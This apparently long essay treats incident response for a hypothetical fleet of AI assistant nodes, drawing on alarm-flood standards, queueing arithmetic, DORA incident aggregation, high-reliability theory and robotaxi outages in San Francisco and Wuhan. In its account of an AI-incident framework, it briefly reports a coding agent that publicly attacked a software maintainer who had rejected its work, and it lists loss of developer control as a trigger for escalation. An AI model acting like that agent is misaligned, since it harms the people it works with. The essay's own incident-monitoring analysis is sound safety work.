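EEMUA 191, a guide issued by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in 1999, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, up to ten alarms should be manageable for an operator, while more than a hundred is definitely excessive. ISA-18.2, a standard first published by the International Society of Automation in 2009, defines a flood as ten or more alarms per operator in ten minutes. The two operators at Milford Haven each received about 125 alarms per ten minutes.

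These limits would mislead the invented company if it copied them directly. Ten alarms in ten minutes allows one minute for each, but a reviewer needs 20 minutes per case. Forty escalations among six reviewers would fall below the flood threshold, at fewer than seven each, even though the team couldn't keep up. The company should measure the load in minutes of work. By that measure, a seventh case within 20 minutes is already more than the team can start. An alert like Waymo's could go off sooner, waking someone at the third case, because at two independent cases a day, three would fall within the same 20 minutes only about once in three and a half years.

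Plant engineers reduce alarm floods partly by removing alarms that give no new information. A short delay, or a gap between the levels at which an alarm switches on and off, keeps it from sounding repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit. Other rules depend on the state of the plant. If a pump has tripped, for example, the system can hide the low-flow alarms downstream, because low flow is expected. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a fixed time. The invented company could similarly hide repeated tickets from a node that a reviewer has already switched off.

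Suppression is risky because a hidden alarm may have a different cause. A downstream pipe can leak while the pump is off, and a switched-off assistant may already have sent wrong advice to customers. Suppression therefore needs a time limit and a record of every hidden alarm.

Engineers rank the remaining alarms by how bad the consequences would be and how much time is left to prevent them. The usual target is about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. With 40 escalations, two would be high priority, compared with 35 if the company classified them as the Milford Haven plant did.

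### Shortening the queue

The table shows how several remedies would change the waits at 02:00, assuming every review still takes 20 minutes. In the row for a shared answer, the first six cases get a full review and the other 34 nodes receive the result.

| Arrangement | Mean wait (minutes) | Longest wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers, no remedy | 57 | 120 |
| Twelve reviewers | 24 | 60 |
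| Nodes settle half the cases themselves | 24 | 60 |
| Shared answer after the first six reviews | 17 | 20 |
| Five urgent cases go first | 57 overall: 0 for urgent cases, 65 for the rest | 120 |
| One of the six reviewers kept for emergency callers | 70 | 140 |

Halving the number of requests helps as much as doubling the staff and costs less. Reducing requests was also Waymo's main repair. But it can remove a check that was catching errors. A car that crosses a dark junction without confirmation will sometimes be wrong, with nobody watching. Before removing a check, a company should look at how often the human answer changed what the node did. Outsiders can't make that judgement for robotaxis. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help.

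Removing one kind of request still leaves the others. An instruction about dark traffic signals, for example, doesn't help a car facing deep water. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo paused its service there again on 18 November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

A shared answer gives the shortest waits in the table, provided the cases have the same cause. Suppose ten of the 40 nodes have a different fault. If the first six cases are a random selection, there is a 15% chance that they include none of those ten, in which case the company will send ten customers the wrong repair. A wrong answer also does more damage when it goes to everyone. The report from Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school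 bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. With a shared answer, that mistake could reach every car in the same position. The company could limit the damage by sending the answer to a few nodes first and checking the result, though the other nodes would wait longer.

When all cases take equally long, priority classes change who waits longest but not the average wait. If the pharmacy's node and four others are urgent, they can start at once, and the remaining 35 customers wait about 8 minutes longer on average. This is worthwhile, but the benefit shrinks as more cases are classed as urgent. With 20 urgent cases, their mean wait is 24 minutes. With 35, the Milford Haven proportion, it is 49 minutes, hardly better than having no classes at all. A reviewer or a fixed rule should assign the class, because customers who learn that the word "urgent" moves them up the queue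 have a strong incentive to use it.

The person or program that ranks a request may also lack the most important fact. Two Waymo cars at dark junctions could send the same request while only one had an ambulance behind it, and the dispatchers who knew which one were on hold. A steady flow of urgent cases can also keep low-priority ones waiting indefinitely. A common remedy is to move a case up one priority class after it has waited for a set time.

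A separate line for emergency services would have let dispatchers share what they knew sooner. Waymo already had a hotline with its own number, but at the March hearing, according to SFCTA, the company attributed the hotline's slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars. A second number helps little if its calls join the same queue, so the company has to set people aside to answer them. In the invented company, setting aside one of the six reviewers lengthens everyone else's mean wait from 57 to 70 minutes. If the nodes also settle half of their cases themselves, the mean wait falls to 30 minutes and the longest to 60.

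Answering the calls may take only a few people. San Francisco's 31 calls took 156 minutes over about five hours, mostly on hold, so one dedicated person would have been free for at least half of the five hours. That is an average, though, and the worst calls came close together between 5:28 and 5:55 p.m., so two or three people would have been safer. Waymo has since promised a line that stays open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A California law now requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

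A remote operator's quick answer helps an ambulance only if the operator can get the car moved. San Francisco's fire department told the March hearing that operators sometimes could not, so firefighters had to move the car themselves. That fallback can also fail. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, the mayor wrote a letter citing reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

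## Deciding whether many reports are one incident

Sending one repair to all 40 nodes works only if their reports have the same cause, and at 02:00 nobody knows whether they do. A cluster is a group of reports that responders handle as one incident because they think the reports share a cause. Responders can fail to group reports that share a cause, or group reports that have different causes.

If the reviewers treat the faulty update as 40 separate cases, they do 34 more reviews than they would with a shared answer, which adds 680 minutes of work. Customers may also get different workarounds for the same fault.

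Merging unrelated faults causes different problems. Suppose the update harmed only 39 of the 40 failing nodes. The other, a theatre's booking assistant, has been failing since midnight because its calendar is out of date. If the company adds the theatre to the cluster, the theatre gets a repair for a fault it doesn't have, and someone may close its ticket along with the others. Including it can also mislead the people looking for the cause, because its fault began two hours before the update. If they assume all 40 failures have one cause, they have a reason to rule out the update.

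Brent Chapman, who led incident management at the messaging company Slack, thinks responders should be slow to merge incidents. In Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026), Chapman says half a dozen open incidents were normal at Slack on a weekday, and incidents that merely overlap are much more common than incidents with a shared cause. Merging is also hard to undo. Chapman advises opening a new incident if responders discover halfway through that two merged incidents are unrelated, instead of trying to split the merged one.

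That advice comes from Slack, which has thousands of engineers and many different services. The invented company gets only two escalations a day, and its nodes all run the same model, so three at once would be unusual. The invented company should therefore suspect a shared cause much sooner than Slack would.

### Counting reports

The simplest trigger is a count. If escalations arrive independently at two a day, the expected number in an hour is λ = 2/24, or about 0.083. The chance of three or more in a given hour is

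1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.00009

A year has 8,760 hours, so this would happen by chance about 0.8 times a year. The table compares this threshold with nearby thresholds. The last column assumes a slow fault that adds an average of one report an hour to the usual two a day.

| Reports within one clock hour | False alarms | Average time until the slow fault sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 29 a year | 3.4 hours |
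| 3 or more | 0.8 a year | 10 hours |
| 4 or more | One in 61 years | 41 hours |

The choice hardly matters at 02:00, but it matters for faults that customers notice one by one. Whether 29 false alarms a year are too many depends on what the company does when the alarm goes off. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes comparing tickets each time, the false alarms take less than ten hours a year, which is worth it to find a slow fault about seven hours sooner. If the alarm automatically shuts down the fleet, 29 a year is far too many.

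Adding a daily count helps with slow faults. Eight or more reports in a calendar day would happen by chance about once in two and a half years. If the slow fault began at midnight, it would reach eight reports after about 7.4 hours on average, so the daily count is faster here and gives fewer false alarms than a threshold of three reports in an hour. The hourly count is still better for sudden failures.

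Counting by clock hour splits reports at 02:50, 03:05 and 03:10 across two hours, even though they arrive within 20 minutes of each other. A company can count over any 60-minute period instead, but it would then get about 2.4 false alarms a year.

These figures also assume a steady flow of reports from a fleet of constant size. If every escalation came in an eight-hour working day, or if the fleet doubled to 80 nodes, three escalations in a clock hour would happen by chance about six times a year. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* identifies the same problem in public counts of AI incidents, which mix how often systems cause harm with how widely people use them and how readily people report the harm. The company should recalculate its threshold whenever the fleet grows.

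How much to trust an alarm depends on how common shared causes are. If one node failure in ten comes from a cause that affects the whole fleet (β = 0.1), the fleet has about 1.8 such failures a year and about 0.6 chance clusters, so three alarms in four are genuine. If β = 0.01, only about one alarm in five is genuine. The company doesn't know its β, so a third report justifies looking for a shared cause but not assuming there is one.

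### Comparing failing and working nodes

Public health investigators do this kind of search when people with food poisoning turn up at different hospitals. Each hospital may see only one or two patients, too few to seem unusual. An agency that collects laboratory results from all the hospitals can compare the genomes of the bacteria, and a close match suggests a common source. Investigators then ask both the patients and people who stayed well what they ate, so they can look for foods that the patients ate more often.

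An AI company can record the model version, latest update, cloud region and settings on every ticket, then check whether the failing nodes share something that the working nodes lack. Suppose 10 of 40 nodes have received an update, and the first three failures are all among those 10. If the update had no effect on failures, this would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. If 35 nodes had the update, the figure would be 66%, so the same three failures would be almost no evidence that the update was responsible. If all 40 had it, there would be no nodes without the update to compare against, and the company would have to rely on timing.

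A reviewer who compares enough features will eventually find a match. With 20 unrelated features, each held by ten nodes, there is about a 22% chance that all three failing nodes share at least one of them. Checking the most likely causes first, usually recent changes, is therefore better. According to Eurofi (2026), changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025.

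### Adding up small incidents

European financial firms must by law count related incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, requires them to report major computing incidents to their supervisors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines an incident as major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two of the thresholds below.

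| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, over 30% of financial counterparts, over 10% of average daily transactions, or any client of particular importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, or a likely breach of regulatory requirements or serious loss of clients |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime for a critical service |
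| Geography | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Over €100,000 |

Incidents that are too small to report alone count as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

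Suppose a bank's payment assistant fails three times in four months for the same reason. Each failure lasts 50 minutes, costs €40,000 and affects few clients, so none of them crosses a reporting threshold. Together they last 150 minutes and cost €120,000, which crosses two thresholds. Under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), the bank must then report them in aggregated form. Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces a nearly identical EU rule for cloud companies and other digital providers, under which the incidents must together meet a threshold for financial loss.

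DORA's rule would have been little help at 02:00, because a monthly check is far too slow and a firm can't apply the rule until it has at least a provisional idea of the root cause. The rule is useful for finding a fault that returns every few weeks but never looks serious enough to investigate.

It also works only within one firm. When a shared supplier fails, each affected firm reports its own major incident. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025 and explains that a single failure can generate dozens of reports. Reports peaked in months with large shared events, such as February, when a storage fault stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours, and April, when Spain and Portugal had a blackout. The number of separate causes was therefore well below 3,383. Under certain conditions,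 a supplier may file one report for all the firms it serves, which is the closest DORA comes to clustering across firms.

Low thresholds cause problems for supervisors too. The banking association AFME worried that one reading of the rules could make almost every incident count as major. It warned that the resulting flood of reports would hide the incidents that might affect the whole financial system, according to Vixio's *EBA Issues Last-Minute DORA Q&As*.

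### Testing a clustering rule on AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues borrowed DORA's idea for AI. They designed a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal the model's weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation before anyone confirms harm.
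4. Does the incident share a root cause with others inside a set time window? If so, assess the group as a whole.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The fourth criterion groups reports by shared cause, which may be technical, a capability of the model, or the context in which it is used. Each kind of cause has its own time window. This is broader than looking for a shared bug. For example, thousands of people who had no contact with each other used Grok to make sexualised images, and their cases had a product feature in common.

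The team applied the criteria to ten incidents. It classified five as "escalate": a state-backed spying campaign that used Claude Code, the Grok images, psychological harm to chatbot users, a cluster of Russian influence campaigns, and an effort to plant Russian propaganda in AI training data. It classified two as "alert", which means sharing information without a joint response: an exposed database at Moltbook (a platform for AI agents) and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. It classified the other three as "discard": an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

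Clustering the reports changed the result for the Grok images and the psychological harm. Each image or conversation was too minor to escalate on its own, and nobody could say whether a particular harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues conclude that rules that assess cases individually will systematically miss harms that accumulate.

The conclusion is convincing, but their scoring is less so. They say that the combined severity of these two incidents triggered escalation, but they also report that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have rested on the team's judgement that the combined harm was more severe than the individual scores indicated. A company that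 adopts the clustering rule also needs a rule for scoring the cluster as a whole.

The framework's designers chose the ten incidents themselves, and there was no independent set of right answers, so the incidents can't show how often the criteria would fail. They are more useful for showing where the criteria are badly worded. A company that looked only at its own data would also miss some clusters. Gomez and Machado (*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, 2026) point out that the influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

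### Harms with no clear start

Some harms are always present, so they never arrive as a cluster. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call such a harm a standing condition. It would permanently set off a trigger that responds to its presence, and would never set off one that requires a distinct event.

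Their solution is tolerance-based monitoring, which means tracking how often a harm occurs and escalating when the rate changes abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. For AI, the team proposes that developers first agree on categories of harm, so that their figures are comparable, and then measure those categories continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, as they do today. Setting tolerances, such as a limit on sudden spikes or on a rise that lasts several weeks, is possible only after these two steps.

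Suppose the assistants in the invented fleet handle 10,000 conversations a day and give overconfident medical advice in 0.2% of them, or about 20 a day. The daily count varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5. If the company escalates when the count is 34 or more, just over three standard deviations above the average, it gets about one false alarm a year. If the average jumped to 40 a day, the count would usually reach 34 on the first day.

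A rise to 25 cases a day would cross the daily limit only about one day in twenty. But over 30 days, the company would see about 750 cases instead of the expected 600, which is above the three-standard-deviation limit of about 674. The company needs the daily limit to catch spikes and the 30-day limit to catch slow growth.

This method's weakness is that it treats the starting rate as normal. Twenty pieces of bad medical advice a day may be unacceptable even if the number never changes, so the company also needs an absolute limit. It should also be careful about updating the baseline, because if it does so every month, a harm can grow slowly for years without triggering an alert. This is a realistic worry, given that Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, but the share rose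 between late 2024 and late 2025.

### The US outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures in the United States looked to many people like one event. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the sequence. Microsoft's email service went down for nearly a day. A router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Several United Airlines apps for pilots failed for 30 minutes, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with its banking services in the same week.

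The explanations for the failures had little in common. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Microsoft blamed a months-old bug, extra traffic and reduced server capacity, the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment, and Chase blamed an internal software bug. Experts told Walker that hacking did not appear to link the failures.

*'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a service that collects complaints about outages, logged 6.4 million complaints in the US in one week. That total made the week look more exceptional than it was, because one failure at a service with 450 million users can produce a huge number of complaints. Walker found that there had been three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. At the typical rate, three or more would fall in the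 same week by chance about one week in nine. Downdetector's research chief also saw "a bit of a coincidence".

The opposing case is reasonable. AI models had been finding software flaws faster than companies could safely fix them. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said that badly applied patches caused the NSA and banking outages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and pointed to patching on a much larger scale than before.

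Both views can be right. Pressure to patch quickly may have made several of these failures more likely, but it wasn't an event that anyone could reverse to fix them all. Responders at Microsoft could have done nothing for the FAA, so merging the incidents would have helped neither. But someone who sets policy on software updates has good reason to study the patching failures together. A practical test for merging is whether one action would end every incident in the group.

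### Three bugs that blurred together

Anthropic's three overlapping bugs of August and September 2025 looked to users like one vague decline in Claude's answers.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Distinguishing sign | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server | 4 September |
| Wrong settings on servers with Google's AI chips | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions | 2 September |
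| A code change exposed a fault in the chips' compiler | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Results changed with unrelated factors, such as debugging tools | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Sonnet 4 was in the worst position, because two of the bugs affected it and the third may have. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the answers users had complained about.

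On 9 September, Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two separate bugs within one open incident. On 12 September the company found that one of them also affected Opus 3, and its later postmortem reported three bugs. Opening a single incident was reasonable at the start, when nobody could tell the complaints apart, but it would have become harmful if engineers had stopped looking after fixing the first bug.

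Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers. Engineers did not immediately connect the two, and Anthropic says it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes. A list of that week's changes would have included all three that mattered: the one on 29 August and the two deployments a few days earlier.

Anthropic also had the opposite problem in spring 2026, when three changes affecting its coding tool led to similar complaints. One lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, one accidentally deleted its earlier reasoning, and one told it to write less. Some users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which sounded like a billing matter. Anthropic believes the deleted reasoning caused both this and the tool's forgetfulness. Symptoms alone are therefore a poor basis for grouping reports into incidents.

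### A procedure for provisional clusters

The company can act quickly on a suspected shared cause and still change its mind later. At 02:00 it could proceed as follows.

1. Form a provisional cluster. A reviewer links the 40 tickets but leaves each one open, so splitting the cluster later only means removing a link. The reviewer then grades the cluster as a whole, which makes it a SEV-1 and brings in a commander.
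2. Name an owner. One of the six reviewers stops taking cases and decides which tickets belong in the cluster.
3. Write down the evidence for and against a shared cause. All the nodes received the update at 02:00, and nearly all of them had worked until then. On the other side, the theatre's fault began at midnight. The differing symptoms count for little. A stronger test is to reverse the update on two nodes and see whether they recover while the others keep failing.
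4. Set the time of the next check. Here it is 02:20, when the other five reviewers finish their first cases. The owner then keeps the cluster, splits it or sets another time. Without a deadline, people may start to treat a guess as an established fact.
5. Agree on a rule for splitting. A ticket leaves the cluster if its fault began before the suspected cause, if its node was never exposed to that cause, or if the node still fails after the repair has worked elsewhere. The owner opens a new incident for it, as Chapman recommends.

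Suppose ten of the 40 nodes have other faults. If the repair reaches every node at 02:30 and the company tests each one, ten tickets stay open. Five reviewers start on five of them immediately and on the other five at 02:50. Without clustering, the last review would have started 70 minutes later. If the company instead closes all 40 tickets when it sends the repair, ten customers still have a faulty assistant and have to report it again.

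## What a node may decide alone and what goes to the centre

While reviewers work out which of the 40 tickets belong together, every node still has customers to answer, and some nodes wait until 04:20 for a decision. The company has to settle in advance what those nodes, or the customers' staff who run them, may do without asking while they wait. Sociologists have debated this division of authority since the 1980s, mostly in relation to nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

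### Perrow's dilemma

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, set out the problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to absorb a failure. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot immediately understand. The argument has four premises:

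1. A failure in a tightly coupled system spreads before people can confer. They have to respond at once and in a prescribed way, which requires central control.
2. Nobody at the centre can foresee every combination of failures in a system with complex interactions. The people closest to the fault need freedom to investigate and to depart from procedure.
3. Some systems, such as nuclear plants, have both properties.
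4. An organisation can't demand unquestioning obedience and independent judgement from the same people at the same time.

Perrow concluded that no distribution of authority suits such systems. He called serious accidents in them "normal" because they follow from the design, however rarely they happen. By contrast, central control works for a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly predictable, and local discretion works for a university, which has many unplanned interactions but plenty of slack.

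At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested too much water, and the operators had been trained not to let the system overfill, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They followed a central rule in a situation that its writers had not foreseen, and part of the core melted.

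The invented fleet also has both properties. The update reached all 40 nodes within a minute, so someone must be able to act for the whole fleet without discussion. But the symptoms differed from node to node, and only the pharmacy's own staff know which refused questions were urgent.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Perrow's fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because people may be able to switch between obedience and judgement. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported seeing this happen when they studied two US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. All of these had few serious accidents for the amount of dangerous work they did.

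Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described three patterns of authority in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). In quiet periods, people follow rank and written procedure. When the tempo rises, such as when many aircraft are landing, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In a recognised emergency, everyone takes a rehearsed role. When an air traffic controller's screen fills up, experienced colleagues gather round it to watch for conflicts, and the supervisor helps instead of giving orders.

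Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Karlene Roberts found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Their 1987 article, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, adds that the navy did not punish a sailor who stopped operations by mistake.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this habit "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Weick had already suggested in 1987 that people who act alone can stay coordinated if the organisation first trains them all in the same assumptions and then lets them decide for themselves. Central control is exercised through training before the event, so it doesn't conflict with local discretion during it.

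This solution only partly carries over to AI. Forty copies of one model share their flaws as well as their assumptions, so every node with discretion may misuse it in the same way. A copy also has no special expertise in what is wrong with the model. The pharmacist has expertise that the centre lacks, so deference to expertise means passing authority to the pharmacist rather than to the pharmacy's AI assistant.

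### Sagan's objection

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had money, discipline and constant training, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of close calls in the archives.

One false alarm began on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. The pilots were starting down the runway when an officer drove towards them, flashing his car's lights to stop them.

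Here the guard used his local authority correctly, but the extra alarms, installed for safety, carried his mistake to another state. Sagan drew several objections to high-reliability theory from cases like this. Backup systems add new interactions. Leaders have other goals besides safety. People who fear blame hide their errors, so the organisation does not learn from them. Strict military discipline can make this worse by encouraging loyalty to the unit over honest reporting, and a civilian company could hardly copy it.

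La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The group had described how a few organisations managed dangerous work well, and did not regard this as a rival to Perrow's theory. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial accidents, argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow had defined complexity and coupling too loosely, and that his theory explained only a small number of accidents.

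Nancy Leveson and colleagues criticised both camps in 2009. They argued that air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that one error doesn't have to affect the next plane, and an aircraft that can't land can usually circle.

All sides rely on case studies. Perrow used accident histories and his own judgement of how complex each system was. The Berkeley group did field observation of organisations it had chosen because they were successful. Neither compared similar organisations that divided authority differently. Sagan had declassified records, but the Volk Field case can support either theory, since the system nearly failed and a person on the spot caught the error. Nobody in this debate measured failure rates under central and local control or studied fleets of AI systems.

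Local discretion also carries a danger that builds slowly, which Scott Snook described in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Over three years, each unit in the operation had adapted the rules to its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, were using a different radio frequency from the fighters. The adaptations did no harm until the units suddenly had to work together. If forty customers each adjust their assistant's instructions, those instructions could diverge in the same way, and the company would find out only when it needed one repair to work for all of them.

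Leveson's point about slack is probably the most useful for an AI fleet. If a node can do something harmless while it waits, the people near it have time to investigate and the centre has time to decide. This harmless behaviour is the node's safe default, meaning what it does when it cannot get an answer from outside.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The safe default for Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan was apparently to stop. On 31 March 2026, about 100 of them stopped at the same time on busy roads.

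Police received the first reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the road at 8:57 p.m. and went out with company staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next day they reported no injuries and were still investigating the cause of the suspected system failure. The count of "at least 100" cars is less official, since Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) traces it to a traffic officer in a video. The officer said passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. The traffic, more than the doors, therefore explains why some passengers stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

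*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu called customer service repeatedly without an answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The trip, normally 20 minutes, took almost two hours. Videos from that evening showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary robotaxis.

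Other passengers had different experiences of the help lines. One told reporters that the car's emergency line cut off several calls and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the service's return. Another passenger's screen promised help within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, but the passenger got through on the emergency line in about ten seconds and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

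Baidu confirmed very little. Its staff told passengers about a network fault, and on 1 April its customer service confirmed that the company had suspended all rides in Wuhan. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported that five months later Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired.

The fullest explanation is in a press article, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which marks 100 days since the stoppage. It reports that losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform triggered a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the robotaxi industry's term for what a car does when it can't safely continue, and the cars stopped where they were. The article names no source for this account. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because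 so many cars stopped at once. That is an inference, and a bad update could also stop 100 cars at once.

What needs fixing depends on the cause. If the cars had only lost their connection, they could probably have driven to the roadside, and the mistake was making them stop by default. If their driving software had failed, stopping may have been the best they could do. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, which suggests it could still drive. But this is one passenger's account, and whatever had failed may have recovered by then.

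### How China responded

National regulators treated the stoppage as a problem for the whole industry. In April, three agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, adds that regulators stopped issuing permits, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or entering new cities. Permits resumed gradually in some cities after the review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources.

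In Wuhan, residents began to see Baidu's cars again in early July, some with safety drivers. By early August, about four months after the suspension, customers could order rides in three outlying districts. Users in one district completed trips, but users in another placed orders and waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August, Baidu changed its terms for riders, which now list network faults and lost communication among the risks a customer accepts by ordering a ride.

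China's industry ministry had published a first draft of a mandatory safety standard for self-driving vehicles in February, before the stoppage. The law firm Sidley's review, *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), explains that this draft allowed remote assistance when a car can't handle a situation alone, such as a malfunction, and required monitoring of the communication link. The rules for Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within set conditions and need no human to take over, were brief and mostly qualitative.

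Under the draft that the ministry opened for comment in June, as iFeng paraphrases it, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and may not leave the problem to the remote staff. Internet Info Agency (2026) similarly reports that Level 4 systems must manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself.

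*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, records that the authorities issued the final standard on 30 July 2026 as GB 44721-2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the June draft, vehicle models that already have approval get until 1 August 2028 to comply. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance. Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, explained the aim of the minimal-risk manoeuvre in an interview with Tang (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. A Level 4 car has to move to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, and stop there. If the press account of Wuhan is right, the cars there did not do this.

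Shanghai measures in force since 30 October 2026 require an operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration car within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer may supervise one car, or up to three with approval, so a hundred cars would need at least 34 officers. Waymo had between two and three remote agents per hundred cars in February 2026, although the two jobs may not be comparable. The 15-minute rule is harder to meet in a mass stoppage, because a hundred cars that stop together need a hundred people unless one person can reach several in time.

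### Testing a default for the whole fleet

Stopping is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, because other drivers can go round it. If 100 cars stop in their lanes along 50 kilometres of ring road, any driver travelling at 60 km/h, including police and tow truck drivers, meets a stationary car every 30 seconds on average. Each car has done what its designers intended, but stopping by default relied on free road space, which the fleet has used up.

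Most defaults rely on a shared resource in this way. If each node that takes the default uses an amount L of the resource, and C is the total available, the default works for at most

k = ⌊C/L⌋

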